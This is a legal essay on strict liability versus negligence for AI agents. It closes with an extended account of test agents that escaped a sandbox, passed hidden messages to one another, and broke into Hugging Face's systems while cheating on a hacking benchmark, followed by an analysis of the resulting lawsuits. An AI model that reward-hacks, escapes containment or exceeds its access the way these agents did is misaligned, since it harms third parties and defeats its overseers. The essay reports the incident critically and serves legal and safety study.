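In December 1860, water from a new reservoir in Lancashire burst through disused mine shafts beneath it and flooded a neighbouring coal mine. John Rylands, who had commissioned the reservoir for his mill, did not know about the shafts. His contractors had found them but failed to block them properly. Thomas Fletcher, who worked the mine, sued Rylands and won, although Rylands himself had not been careless.

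In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords upheld Justice Blackburn's judgment that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril". One of his examples was cattle that stray into a neighbour's corn, so the rule is closely related to the rules on animals. English judges have since narrowed it to cover only foreseeable kinds of damage to land.

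American courts developed a rule of strict liability for ultrahazardous activities, which remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Lawyers also call them abnormally dangerous, and the standard example is blasting with explosives. If running a powerful AI agent belongs in the same category, its victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless, which may be hard when nobody could have predicted what the agent did.

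### A chemical spill near Chicago

The leading American opinion on ultrahazardous activity, *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (Posner, 1990), concerns a railway accident. In January 1979, the chemical company American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a highly toxic and flammable ingredient of acrylic fibres, into a leased tank car in Louisiana. The car was bound for New Jersey when workers at a railway yard just south of Chicago saw liquid gushing from its bottom outlet. The authorities evacuated about 3,000 people for a few hours. Only about a quarter of the load had escaped, but the state ordered the company that ran the yard to clean up, at a cost of $981,022.75.

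That company, Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, sued Cyanamid. It claimed that Cyanamid had maintained the car negligently, and that Cyanamid was strictly liable because sending such a chemical through a large city was abnormally dangerous. The trial judge, Moran (1987), accepted the second claim. The appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner, reversed that decision.

Both judges applied section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an earlier edition of the American Law Institute's summary of the law. It lists six factors for a court to weigh:

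1. whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or possessions
2. how likely it is that the harm will be great
3. whether reasonable care is unable to eliminate the risk
4. how far the activity is out of common usage
5. whether the activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens
6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, says that Posner gave most weight to whether reasonable care could prevent the accident. If people can prevent a type of accident by being careful, the threat of liability for negligence is enough to make them careful. Strict liability is useful for accidents that care cannot prevent, because it gives people a reason to move the activity elsewhere, change it, or do less of it.

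Posner's model was *Guille v Swan* (1822), in which a balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden and a crowd that rushed to help him trampled the crop. The balloonist had to pay, although he had not been careless, because nobody at the time could control where a balloon would land. But acrylonitrile does not eat through steel, and a well-maintained tank car would hardly ever leak. Someone had been careless, so Posner saw no reason to abandon the ordinary negligence rule, and the court sent the case back to be decided under it.

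Posner named four companies that might have been careless: Cyanamid, the separate company that owned the car, the railway that delivered it, and perhaps Indiana Harbor itself. Knowing that care would have prevented an accident does little for a victim who cannot prove which company failed to take it. An AI agent's victim may have the same difficulty proving whether the developer, the deployer, the user or the supplier of a software tool was careless.

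Sykes thinks the result was sensible but would have preferred a different reason for it. Indiana Harbor was in the business of moving dangerous chemicals, was part of the same chain of contracts, and had arguably accepted the risk. A family with a poisoned well would have had a much stronger claim to strict liability. *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History* (2023) is harsher, and argues that Posner's influence has made courts reluctant to classify any activity as abnormally dangerous, even when a business imposes high risks on other people.

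Posner distinguished the leak at the yard from an earlier case in which a court had imposed strict liability for a petrol tanker explosion. He pointed out that the explosion could have destroyed the evidence of negligence, whereas the leak had not. An agent whose deployer keeps no logs is more like the exploded tanker. On that reasoning, the case for strict liability would be stronger against a company that cannot reconstruct what its agent did.

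### Why the mink farmer lost

Strict liability for an ultrahazardous activity does not cover everything that results from it, as Hamley (1954) explains in *Foster v. Preston Mill Co*. In May 1951 a logging company in Washington State was blasting a road a little over two miles from B. W. Foster's mink ranch. Mother mink are very excitable while their young are small. The blasts rattled boxes on their cages, and the ranch manager estimated that the mothers had killed 35 or 40 of their kittens by the time he told the company. The company switched to smaller charges but kept blasting, because a pause of several weeks would have added another season to the work. Foster claimed for the kittens that died after the warning, and the trial court awarded him $1,953.68.

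The Washington Supreme Court reversed the award. Blasting is ultrahazardous because flying debris and shock waves can injure people and damage property. The noise that reached the ranch was moderate and an ordinary part of life in the area, and the court attributed the loss to the "exceedingly nervous disposition of mink". Strict liability is usually limited to an activity's characteristic risk, which is the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous.

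A Utah court had already rejected a similar claim in *Madsen v. East Jordan Irr. Co* (1942), after 108 mother mink killed 230 of their young. By Hamley's account, the claim failed because the mothers' own behaviour broke the chain of causation. A company might argue the same about an agent that did something unexpected, but strict liability for things that act by themselves would be worthless if every such act ended the owner's liability. The Henleys had to pay even though the horses chose to bolt.

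The logging company also knew by then what its blasts were doing to the mink, but that did not make frightening mink a characteristic risk of blasting. The court accepted, though, that someone in Foster's position might succeed on another legal ground. Similarly, a developer that knows its model sometimes gives bad advice about medicines is easier to sue for negligence, but its knowledge does not make bad advice the reason the model is ultrahazardous.

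Anyone who wants strict liability for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, therefore has to say what its characteristic risk is. A rule based on the risk that a model will help to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid would cover rare disasters, but not a business's loss when its agent deletes its customer records. If the risk is instead that an AI system will cause unexpected harm, the rule would cover nearly every accident, but it would also include ordinary office assistants, which are hard to compare with dynamite.

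### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* replaces the six factors with two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be a matter of common usage. Social value and location are no longer separate factors, although many American courts still consider them.

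Gabriel Weil, a law professor and the best-known advocate of strict liability for advanced AI, thinks the common-usage condition is the easier one. A critic wrote that even Weil accepts that training and deploying such systems would be very unlikely to count as abnormally dangerous. Weil replied that this misrepresents him, and that the main question is whether a highly significant risk remains despite reasonable care. He does not treat present law as sufficient, though, and writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that current law requires provable negligence and that moving to strict liability would require action.

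#### Danger that remains despite care

Posner held that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not of substances such as acrylonitrile. In a case about an AI agent, a court would therefore have to examine what somebody did with a model, such as training it, releasing it, or giving it the password to a hospital's systems.

*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) applies the six factors to software that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. The software used patients' predicted costs as a measure of their needs. Less money had been spent on Black patients in the past, so the software ranked them as less needy than equally sick white patients. A 2019 study found that correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried predicting health as well as cost,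 which reduced the bias by 84%.

The weakest step in Henson's argument is her conclusion from the remaining 16% that reasonable care could not eliminate the danger. In the experiment, one design change removed most of the harm, which is the kind of evidence that led Posner to choose negligence. Henson accepts that a court might find this harm foreseeable, because past spending is an obviously poor substitute for medical need.

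An agent that acts by itself is a better example. Testing and restricted permissions reduce, but do not eliminate, the risk that it will do something destructive. Whether the remaining risk is "highly significant" depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, so an agent that could shut down a hospital's ventilators might qualify at a failure rate that would be acceptable in an agent that books meeting rooms.

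#### Physical harm

The *Restatement (Third)* limits strict liability for these activities to physical harm, and Henson also excludes purely economic losses. The rule would therefore not cover an agent that sends a company's savings to the wrong account, however dangerous the activity. The railroad's cleanup bill would meet this requirement because the soil and water were physically contaminated. Deleted data is a harder case because courts disagree about whether data is property that someone can damage.

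#### Common usage

The trial judge in the Cyanamid case took common usage to depend on how many people carry out an activity, not on how often it happens. Very few companies shipped acrylonitrile in 20,000-gallon loads, even though somebody did it almost every day. Weil similarly argues that training and deploying frontier models are clearly uncommon because they require enormous computing resources. On this reasoning, strict liability could still apply even though more than a billion people use AI.

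The difficulty for Weil is that an activity can be common even when only a few companies carry it out. The official comments on the *Restatement (Third)* give the example of electricity. One company may supply a whole town, but the wires reach nearly every home, so supplying electricity is in common usage. A chatbot on a billion phones looks similar in this respect.

Henson would drop the condition for AI. She argues that people accept familiar risks but often do not know when AI is making decisions about them. She cites a survey in which only 30% of Americans could identify all six examples of AI in everyday life. This is a fair objection to treating use as consent, particularly for the patients the hospital software ranked, but it has less force for someone who knowingly gives an agent her email password.

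The better answer is to describe the activity more narrowly. Releasing an agent with advanced hacking skills onto a live network is uncommon, even though using a chatbot to write letters is common. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) warns that this answer may not last, because more and more developers will be able to build models with such skills. If everyone takes up a dangerous activity, the condition that the activity be uncommon can remove strict liability just as the number of victims is rising.

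| Activity | Serious physical danger despite care? | Common usage? | Case for strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing letters with a chatbot | No | Yes | Very weak |
| Giving an agent access to a company's accounts | Mostly a financial danger | Increasingly | Weak |
| Letting an agent control hospital equipment | Possibly | No | Arguable |
| Testing a model's ability to attack computers | Depends on how well the test is isolated and what it could reach | No | Arguable |

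The last row is no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI's test agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

#### Value and place

Under the older test, the value of AI counts against strict liability. Henson expects a court to find the hospital software worth its dangers, because it can shorten hospital stays and direct care to people who need it. She still concludes, based on the first three factors, that the software may be abnormally dangerous.

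She would also drop the factor about place because, she argues, an AI system's physical location has little to do with its danger. That is true of the building that houses the computers, but the network an agent can reach is also a kind of location. A hacking test that is fairly safe on an isolated computer is dangerous on one with an internet connection. Posner valued strict liability partly because it encourages people to move a dangerous activity somewhere safer, and developers can move an agent far more easily than a railway can move its yards.

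#### Misuse by other people

Most courts have refused to impose this form of strict liability on people who sell dangerous things. A gun is dangerous mainly because of what a buyer may do with it, and the section 20 test covers only risks that remain when everyone takes reasonable care, so it excludes the risk that a buyer will commit murder. Ramakrishnan thinks a general rule of strict liability for misuse would also be absurd. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would want the developer held liable just because the model taught well.

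This objection does not apply when nobody misuses the agent. If a company tells its own agent to find savings and the agent switches off a hospital's refrigerators, the company is like the person blasting, not the person who sold the dynamite. The seller's defence is also weaker for a developer that runs the model on its own computers. Posner doubted that a chemical company could be expected to study railways and choose the safest route, but a developer that processes every request can monitor its model and stop it. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download is much closer to an ordinary seller, because it can neither monitor the model nor stop it.

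### Who should pay for accidents that care cannot prevent?

A legislature could impose strict liability whatever the *Restatement* requires, so the argument is also about whether it should. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development with blasting and keeping a pet tiger, which both carry strict liability. The argument for strict liability is that a company should not keep the profits of a risky experiment while strangers bear the losses from its accidents. An English judge reasoned similarly about a new technology in *Powell v Fall* (1880), a case about a steam engine on a public road. If the profits from a dangerous machine will not pay for the damage, he said, the machine is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed".

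In *Just Strict Liability*, Cristina Tilley argues that members of a community owe each other a kind of care that involves noticing people, understanding their situation and responding as a human would. Someone who hands this work to a machine, such as a self-driving car, a robot journalist or a facial recognition system, gives up the ability to provide that care. Tilley considers this a failure towards the people affected, even when the decision was reasonable, and thinks strict liability should compensate them for the harm. Her argument does not depend on how dangerous the machine is.

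Unlike the comparison with dynamite, this explains why a person might feel wronged by an automated decision that was no riskier than a human one. It also gives the victim a claim to an answer even if no one deserves blame. But it is hard to say how far the argument extends. Matthias's elevator replaced a human operator who could have noticed an executive waiting on the 34th floor, yet few people would say that a building wrongs its visitors by installing automatic elevators. And if a self-driving car injures fewer people than human drivers do, a company that chooses it might reasonably claim to be showing more care for pedestrians.

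Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with changes, as the main rule for frontier AI, mainly because AI has benefits that developers cannot charge for. Suppose a developer must decide how freely its chatbot should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Good answers help many people, but the developer earns little from each. If it must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it will make the chatbot refuse too often. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

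Weil had argued in 2024 that governments could better encourage such benefits by subsidising the useful kinds of AI. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the decision about the medicine, because the developer would get the money whether or not the chatbot answered. To change it, a subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular situations, and it is hard to see how any government could run such a scheme.

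This argument is strong for chatbots that give information to the public. It is weaker for an agent that does a company's accounts, since most of the benefit goes to the company, which can pay for it. The argument also concerns which activities the law should encourage, and under it, the injured person pays for a benefit that others enjoy.

#### When the developer cannot pay

Ramakrishnan's other main argument is that strict liability works badly when the damage from a disaster exceeds the company's assets. In his example, a developer with assets of $5 billion has a model that might cause $200 billion of damage, and it can choose among three levels of precaution. Since the developer cannot lose more than it owns, a 1% chance of disaster has an expected cost of about $50 million to the developer and $2 billion to society. The table gives calculations based on his figures.

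| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

Under strict liability, a company that cared only about money would choose basic precautions, even though comprehensive ones are by far the best for society. A negligence rule can lead the company to take more care. If a court treats advanced precautions as reasonable care, a developer that takes them spends $50 million and owes nothing after a disaster, which is less than the $60 million for basic precautions.

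Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to take comprehensive precautions, but by his own figures the incentive is too weak. If the court demands these precautions, taking them costs the developer $200 million, while ignoring the court and risking bankruptcy costs $60 million. Negligence is therefore better than strict liability here only if the legal standard is low enough that the developer would rather meet it.

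Supporters of strict liability have proposed two remedies. Henson would copy the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which American nuclear operators must buy insurance, and all of them contribute if one accident costs more than its operator's policy covers. An insurer that charged more for risky models would restore some of the incentive that bankruptcy removes. But the Act caps liability, so it does not make the industry pay for the worst possible accident. The podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024) presents the other remedy, which is to let people sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. Courts would award punitive damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, while the company still exists and can pay.

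#### A middle position

Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer a developer's negligence from a model's behaviour alone if the model does something that would be a crime or deliberate wrong if a human did it, or if it clearly falls short of what people can legitimately expect. A bolder version of his proposal would require the developer to prove that it took care. This resembles the German rule for working animals, which also puts the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence.

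Ramakrishnan also identifies a case in which ordinary negligence law fails. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer. The customer has lost only money, and American law imposes a duty to avoid carelessly causing financial harm only in narrow circumstances, so the customer may be unable to recover the loss from the developer or anyone else. He proposes extending the duty of care to cover such cases. For the losses that agents cause most often, this change would probably help victims more than classifying AI as ultrahazardous, because that classification would still cover only physical harm.

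### If better testing would have helped

Posner's reasoning creates a problem for a developer that blames an accident on its agent's unpredictability. If better testing or tighter permissions would have prevented the accident at a reasonable cost, the developer was negligent. If no such precaution would have prevented it, the agent's unpredictability becomes the main argument for holding the developer strictly liable.

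Most real cases will be partly one and partly the other. The company in the earlier example runs an agent 50,000 times and can expect five failures. If each failure injures someone at a cost of $100,000, the expected harm is $500,000. Extra testing that costs $100,000 would prevent four of the five failures. A common test of negligence, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Spending $100,000 to avoid $400,000 of harm is worthwhile, so a company that skips the testing is careless. If preventing the last failure would cost another $300,000, it is reasonable not to try.

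One expected injury remains, and under negligence the victim pays for it. Strict liability would transfer that $100,000 to the company without changing how much testing it should do, but it might change whether the company runs the agent at all. If the company expects a profit of $60,000 after testing, it will run the agent under negligence but not under strict liability. Not running it is a good result if nobody else benefits from the agent, but a bad one if customers would gain $200,000 that the company cannot charge them for. Ramakrishnan's argument applies in the second case.

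An expected loss of this size would probably not count as a highly significant risk, so under current American doctrine the company may escape both kinds of liability. It would escape because the remaining risk was small and expensive to remove, not because its agent was unpredictable. Courts treat many ordinary accidents with cars and kitchen knives the same way.

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether negligence can deal with larger risks that nobody knows how to remove. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence is useless against behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent", because a court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that not releasing the model is a precaution. He cites Lord Reid, a judge in the House of Lords, who said in a 1951 case that if people cannot play cricket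 on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Courts have likewise held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use.

Ramakrishnan is right that the law allows this. A developer would make a bad impression on a jury by saying that its model was dangerous, that it had no idea how to make it safer, and that it released it anyway. He reports finding no AI company that has used this defense. Companies say instead that they took reasonable precautions. Still, a court may hesitate to decide that a company should have kept a widely used product off the market, and a victim may struggle to prove it. Strict liability would remove the need to settle that question.

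Negligence and section 20 both require a foreseeable risk, so neither covers a kind of harm that nobody could have foreseen. To fill this gap, Henson would make the inability to foresee harm a sufficient reason for strict liability. Her example draws on research in which AI systems trained to predict patients' race from X-rays did so accurately, though experts could not explain how. She imagines a cancer detector that picks up this ability without being trained to, and then misdiagnoses Black patients more often.

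Her proposal conflicts with her own statement that there is no adequate reason to impose strict liability on people who had no way of knowing that their conduct was harmful. Her comparison with nuclear power does not resolve the conflict, because the builders of early reactors knew that radiation could kill people, even though they could not say when an accident would happen. A cancer detector that misses cancers is similar. Perhaps nobody foresaw that it would learn to recognise race, but wrong diagnoses are the most obvious danger of a diagnostic machine, and its developer could have compared its error rates for different groups of patients before any hospital used it.

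## OpenAI's test agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack it. In a technical report published that August, OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

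### The break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from the rest of the company and from the internet. It switched off the filters that stop its public models from doing dangerous hacking, to see what the models could do without them. The two models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with more safeguards, and a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to persist with hard tasks and work with other agents. The prototype carried out most of the attack.

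The agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere, and several guessed that Hugging Face might have them. They escaped from the sandbox through an unknown flaw in an internal service for installing software. They also used this service to leave each other messages. On the public internet they found access keys belonging to Hugging Face's users, and they used these keys and some other flaws to get into the company's own systems. Less than 13 hours after first running commands there, they had administrator access to several parts of its infrastructure. They copied four private code repositories and some private data.

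Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the attack and that the company had informed the police. Hugging Face could tell that autonomous agents had carried it out, but it did not know whose they were. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

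OpenAI discovered its part in the attack almost by accident. On 19 July it received an alert about strange activity in its own network, which agents were by then attacking. Its security staff traced the activity to the hacking test, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. The next day, OpenAI announced that its models had caused the break-in.

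Both companies could eventually explain in detail what had happened. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, and OpenAI also had the reasoning its agents had written down as they worked. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report in late July with OpenAI's short update. OpenAI published its full report four weeks later. The company could account for the attack even though the models' inner workings may be opaque.

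### What OpenAI knew in advance

The agents had escaped before. OpenAI's report gives this sequence for 2026:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did or saw |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | One tried to reach the internet to finish a blocked task and failed. Others began leaving each other notes | No reaction reported |
| By 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | Around this time, one team saw the notes and the forbidden internet access |
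| 26–27 June | Some took administrator control of the software service | After an alert, staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that it could continue |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use crashed the service | Staff discovered the takeover, shut the service down, closed the known holes and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Some found a new way out and attacked Hugging Face | No reaction reported until the alert of 19 July |

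According to the report, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the agents' message board in early July, or understand why it mattered. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI also found only afterwards, when it searched the records of the prototype's training, that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased as training went on. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. One agent, for example, got a reward for copying a program that it was supposed to recreate without seeing it. These findings help to explain what happened in July, but they are not evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew in June.

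### The lawsuit of 29 September

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's view that this appears to be the first public case that tries to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its own rogue systems. According to the complaint, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack.

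Hugging Face is not a party to the lawsuit. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group went ahead because the obvious plaintiff was doing nothing.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the legal argument. California's computer crime law forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission, or causing such access. LASST says OpenAI broke this law, and is suing it under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. LASST has to show that it was itself injured, so it relies on the dozens of hours its staff diverted to briefing regulators and the public. In *California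 Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's highest court held that staff time diverted in this way can count as an injury.

LASST asks for its legal fees and a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. It does not seek damages or plead strict liability. OpenAI replied that the suit is "completely without merit".

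The word "knowingly" is LASST's main difficulty. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST alleges both that the agents knowingly accessed Hugging Face and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it.

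According to the complaint, some of the agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning. To use this as proof of what OpenAI knew, a court would have to treat a program's reasoning as its owner's knowledge, which is a large step. In the *Quoine* case, the Singapore judges refused to look for knowledge in the software and asked what its programmer knew. California now bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but losing that defence would not by itself prove that OpenAI knew anything.

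The evidence about the employees points to negligence more clearly than to knowledge. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises LASST's claim that OpenAI knew its agents "were running amok". Some staff did know that agents had reached the internet in May and were misusing the software service in June, but OpenAI's account gives no sign that any employee knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Wilful blindness would require that someone suspected the agents were entering other companies' systems and chose not to look. The staff who decided on 27 June to let the test continue are the most likely candidates, but they may simply have misjudged what they were seeing.

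### California's lawsuit of 16 November

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appears to be the first suit by a US state over the incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition, mainly because OpenAI allegedly misled the public about how safely it tested its models. It also alleges public nuisance, a wrong against the community as a whole. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) explains the state's theory that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

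The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and tested models it knew to be dangerous, making the attack "entirely foreseeable". This is easier to prove than LASST's allegation, because the state need not show that anyone knew about the access to Hugging Face. At one point in the complaint, the state says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of the earlier escapes. OpenAI may have been reckless if it ignored them, but was at most negligent if it missed them.

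California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Like LASST, California does not plead strict liability. State attorneys general sometimes plead it against AI companies, as Florida did in its June suit over ChatGPT (PPC Land, 2026). California may have seen little need for it, since the state is asking for orders and penalties rather than compensation.

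OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with Bonta's office, but according to the complaint, it answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted documents. Also according to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own investigation led it to contact Hugging Face on 20 July.

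The complaint adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents may not be comparable to the 30 or so warnings that Marjorie Knoller had about her dogs, because a warning counts against a defendant only if someone received it in time. OpenAI gave the figure after July, and it may have found many of the cases only by searching old records.

As of early December 2026, the San Francisco court is not known to have ruled on either suit, so the allegations are untested. Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). In its public replies to the two suits, OpenAI does not blame the machines either.

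### OpenAI as the agents' keeper

Neither suit relies on the law of animals, but a rule adapted from it would fit these facts fairly well. OpenAI built the models, ran the test and set the tasks, so it was clearly the keeper. The company that made the faulty software service resembles the supplier of a weak fence. A keeper whose horse gets through such a fence still has to compensate the driver it hits, even if he can then claim against the supplier.

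The first of the Animals Act's three conditions for ordinary species is easy to satisfy, because an agent with advanced hacking skills and no filters can do severe damage once it reaches the internet.

For the second condition, the particular circumstances that bring out the behaviour are fairly clear. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the message board as they spent more effort on a task. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. In July the UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar case, in which a model tried to break into the institute's own test systems to find answers to an impossible benchmark. These agents behaved much more like a frightened horse than like the horse in *Freeman*, which bucked at no particular time. Chance may have determined which agent got out first, but it doesn't explain why so many of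 them were trying to get out.

On the third condition, knowledge, OpenAI would probably argue that it resembles the keeper in *Ford*, who knew that horses rear but not that an internal injury could be the cause. In its report, OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. If a court described the circumstances that precisely, it might well find that nobody at OpenAI had known about them. But a court could also describe them more broadly, as a hacking agent that is stuck on a task and looking for a way around it. OpenAI's staff had seen most of that behaviour by 27 June, though it is less clear that they understood the cause.

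OpenAI could add that it closed the known holes on 5 and 6 July and that the agents then escaped through a different one. That is a reasonable answer to a claim of negligence, but a poor one under the keeper's rule, which does not excuse a keeper for having taken reasonable care. Closing the holes also suggests that OpenAI knew its agents broke out, just as a farmer who mends a fence after his horse has broken through it knows that the horse breaks fences. The company would not necessarily be helped by its leaders' being unaware of the message board, because an employee's knowledge can count as the keeper's.

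OpenAI's remark that every major lab faces the same problem would help it more in an American court than in an English one. The *Restatement* rule covers only a tendency that is abnormal for the animal's category. If all advanced models try to cheat on impossible tests, the tendency is normal and strict liability does not apply. The victim could reply that the right category is OpenAI's own models, among which the prototype stood out.

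Even so, Hugging Face might recover very little. It had to rebuild computers, replace credentials and hire outside specialists, and some of its private data was exposed. Neither the Act nor the *Restatement* clearly covers these losses.

### Was anyone at OpenAI reckless?

Delangue's belief that OpenAI had no malicious intent would not settle this question, because a person can be reckless without malice, by recognising a serious risk and taking it without a good enough reason.

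OpenAI built the sandbox partly to prevent uncontrolled network activity, so people there had obviously considered that an agent might get out. It is harder to show that they were aware of a risk to other companies. In May some agents had already used Hugging Face users' access keys, which they had found in public, but OpenAI has not said that anyone noticed this at the time. A responder who thought on 27 June that the agents were misbehaving only inside OpenAI's research network would not have been reckless about an attack on Hugging Face.

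The decision to restart the tests on 7 July looks more serious. By then staff had found that agents had taken administrator control of the software service, and anyone who knew about both this and the internet access in May would have had good reason to fear another escape. But the team that saw the escape, the staff who handled the alerts and the leaders who oversaw them may all have been different people. The same problem of scattered knowledge defeated the prosecution over the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. LASST and California avoid much of this problem by suing the company and asking for orders, but a prosecutor trying to convict an individual could not.

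OpenAI has a good justification for running hacking tests in general. Without them it would have to guess how dangerous a model was before releasing it, and a test with the filters on would measure the filters as well as the model. But OpenAI also has to justify the risk it took in this test, when it could have used stronger isolation, monitored more closely or paused after 27 June. None of these would have made the test worthless. After the incident, OpenAI at first cut off all outside network access for its research agents. A delay of a few weeks in July would have had some drawbacks, but someone who understood the danger probably wouldn't have accepted it to avoid them.

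If nobody had connected the warnings, the company could still have been negligent. Some readers will feel this lets OpenAI off too lightly, since a business that runs hundreds of hacking agents ought to make sure that one person sees all the warnings. That is a fair criticism of how the company was organised, and it means the failure to connect the warnings was a human failure, even if it does not make any individual reckless.

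### Porcaro's argument for ultrahazardous liability

Eight days after OpenAI's announcement, Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School argued for a simpler approach in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). He starts with the companies' own claims that their models are rapidly getting better at hacking and that guardrails will always be imperfect because the systems are complex, unpredictable and open to any kind of input. He asks why advanced AI should not be treated like blasting if some danger to digital infrastructure remains whatever the company does.

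Under his proposal, the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it might be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. Courts would not have to define reasonable care in a field that changes every few months. Companies would also have a stronger reason to develop better safeguards and could no longer pass the cost of accidents on to others.

Porcaro concedes that the argument "isn't a slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally identified ultrahazardous activities by their risk of physical harm, not financial loss or data theft. He thinks judges might extend the doctrine, especially where a hack could cause physical harm, or that state legislatures could. It is plausible that judges would do so for an agent that might reach a power grid or a hospital, but less plausible for the break-in at Hugging Face, where no one was hurt and the agents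 were looking for the answers to a test.

He also calls the OpenAI case "a perfect example", but that seems wrong, because OpenAI's report largely lists precautions it could have taken and now intends to take. In its preliminary experiments, the prompts and software from its public products made models more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during the same test. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI could not have used all of these safeguards in a test of raw ability, but it could have watched the agents more closely and isolated them better. That makes this an ordinary negligence case under Judge Posner's reasoning in the acrylonitrile case.

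Porcaro's view has some support. The agents escaped in July through a flaw nobody knew about, in a service OpenAI had repaired days earlier. As models get better at finding such flaws, an adequate sandbox may become useless within a year, and no one will be able to say with confidence how much care is enough. If that happens, testing the most capable models could satisfy the first condition even when a careful company does it, provided the danger is physical.

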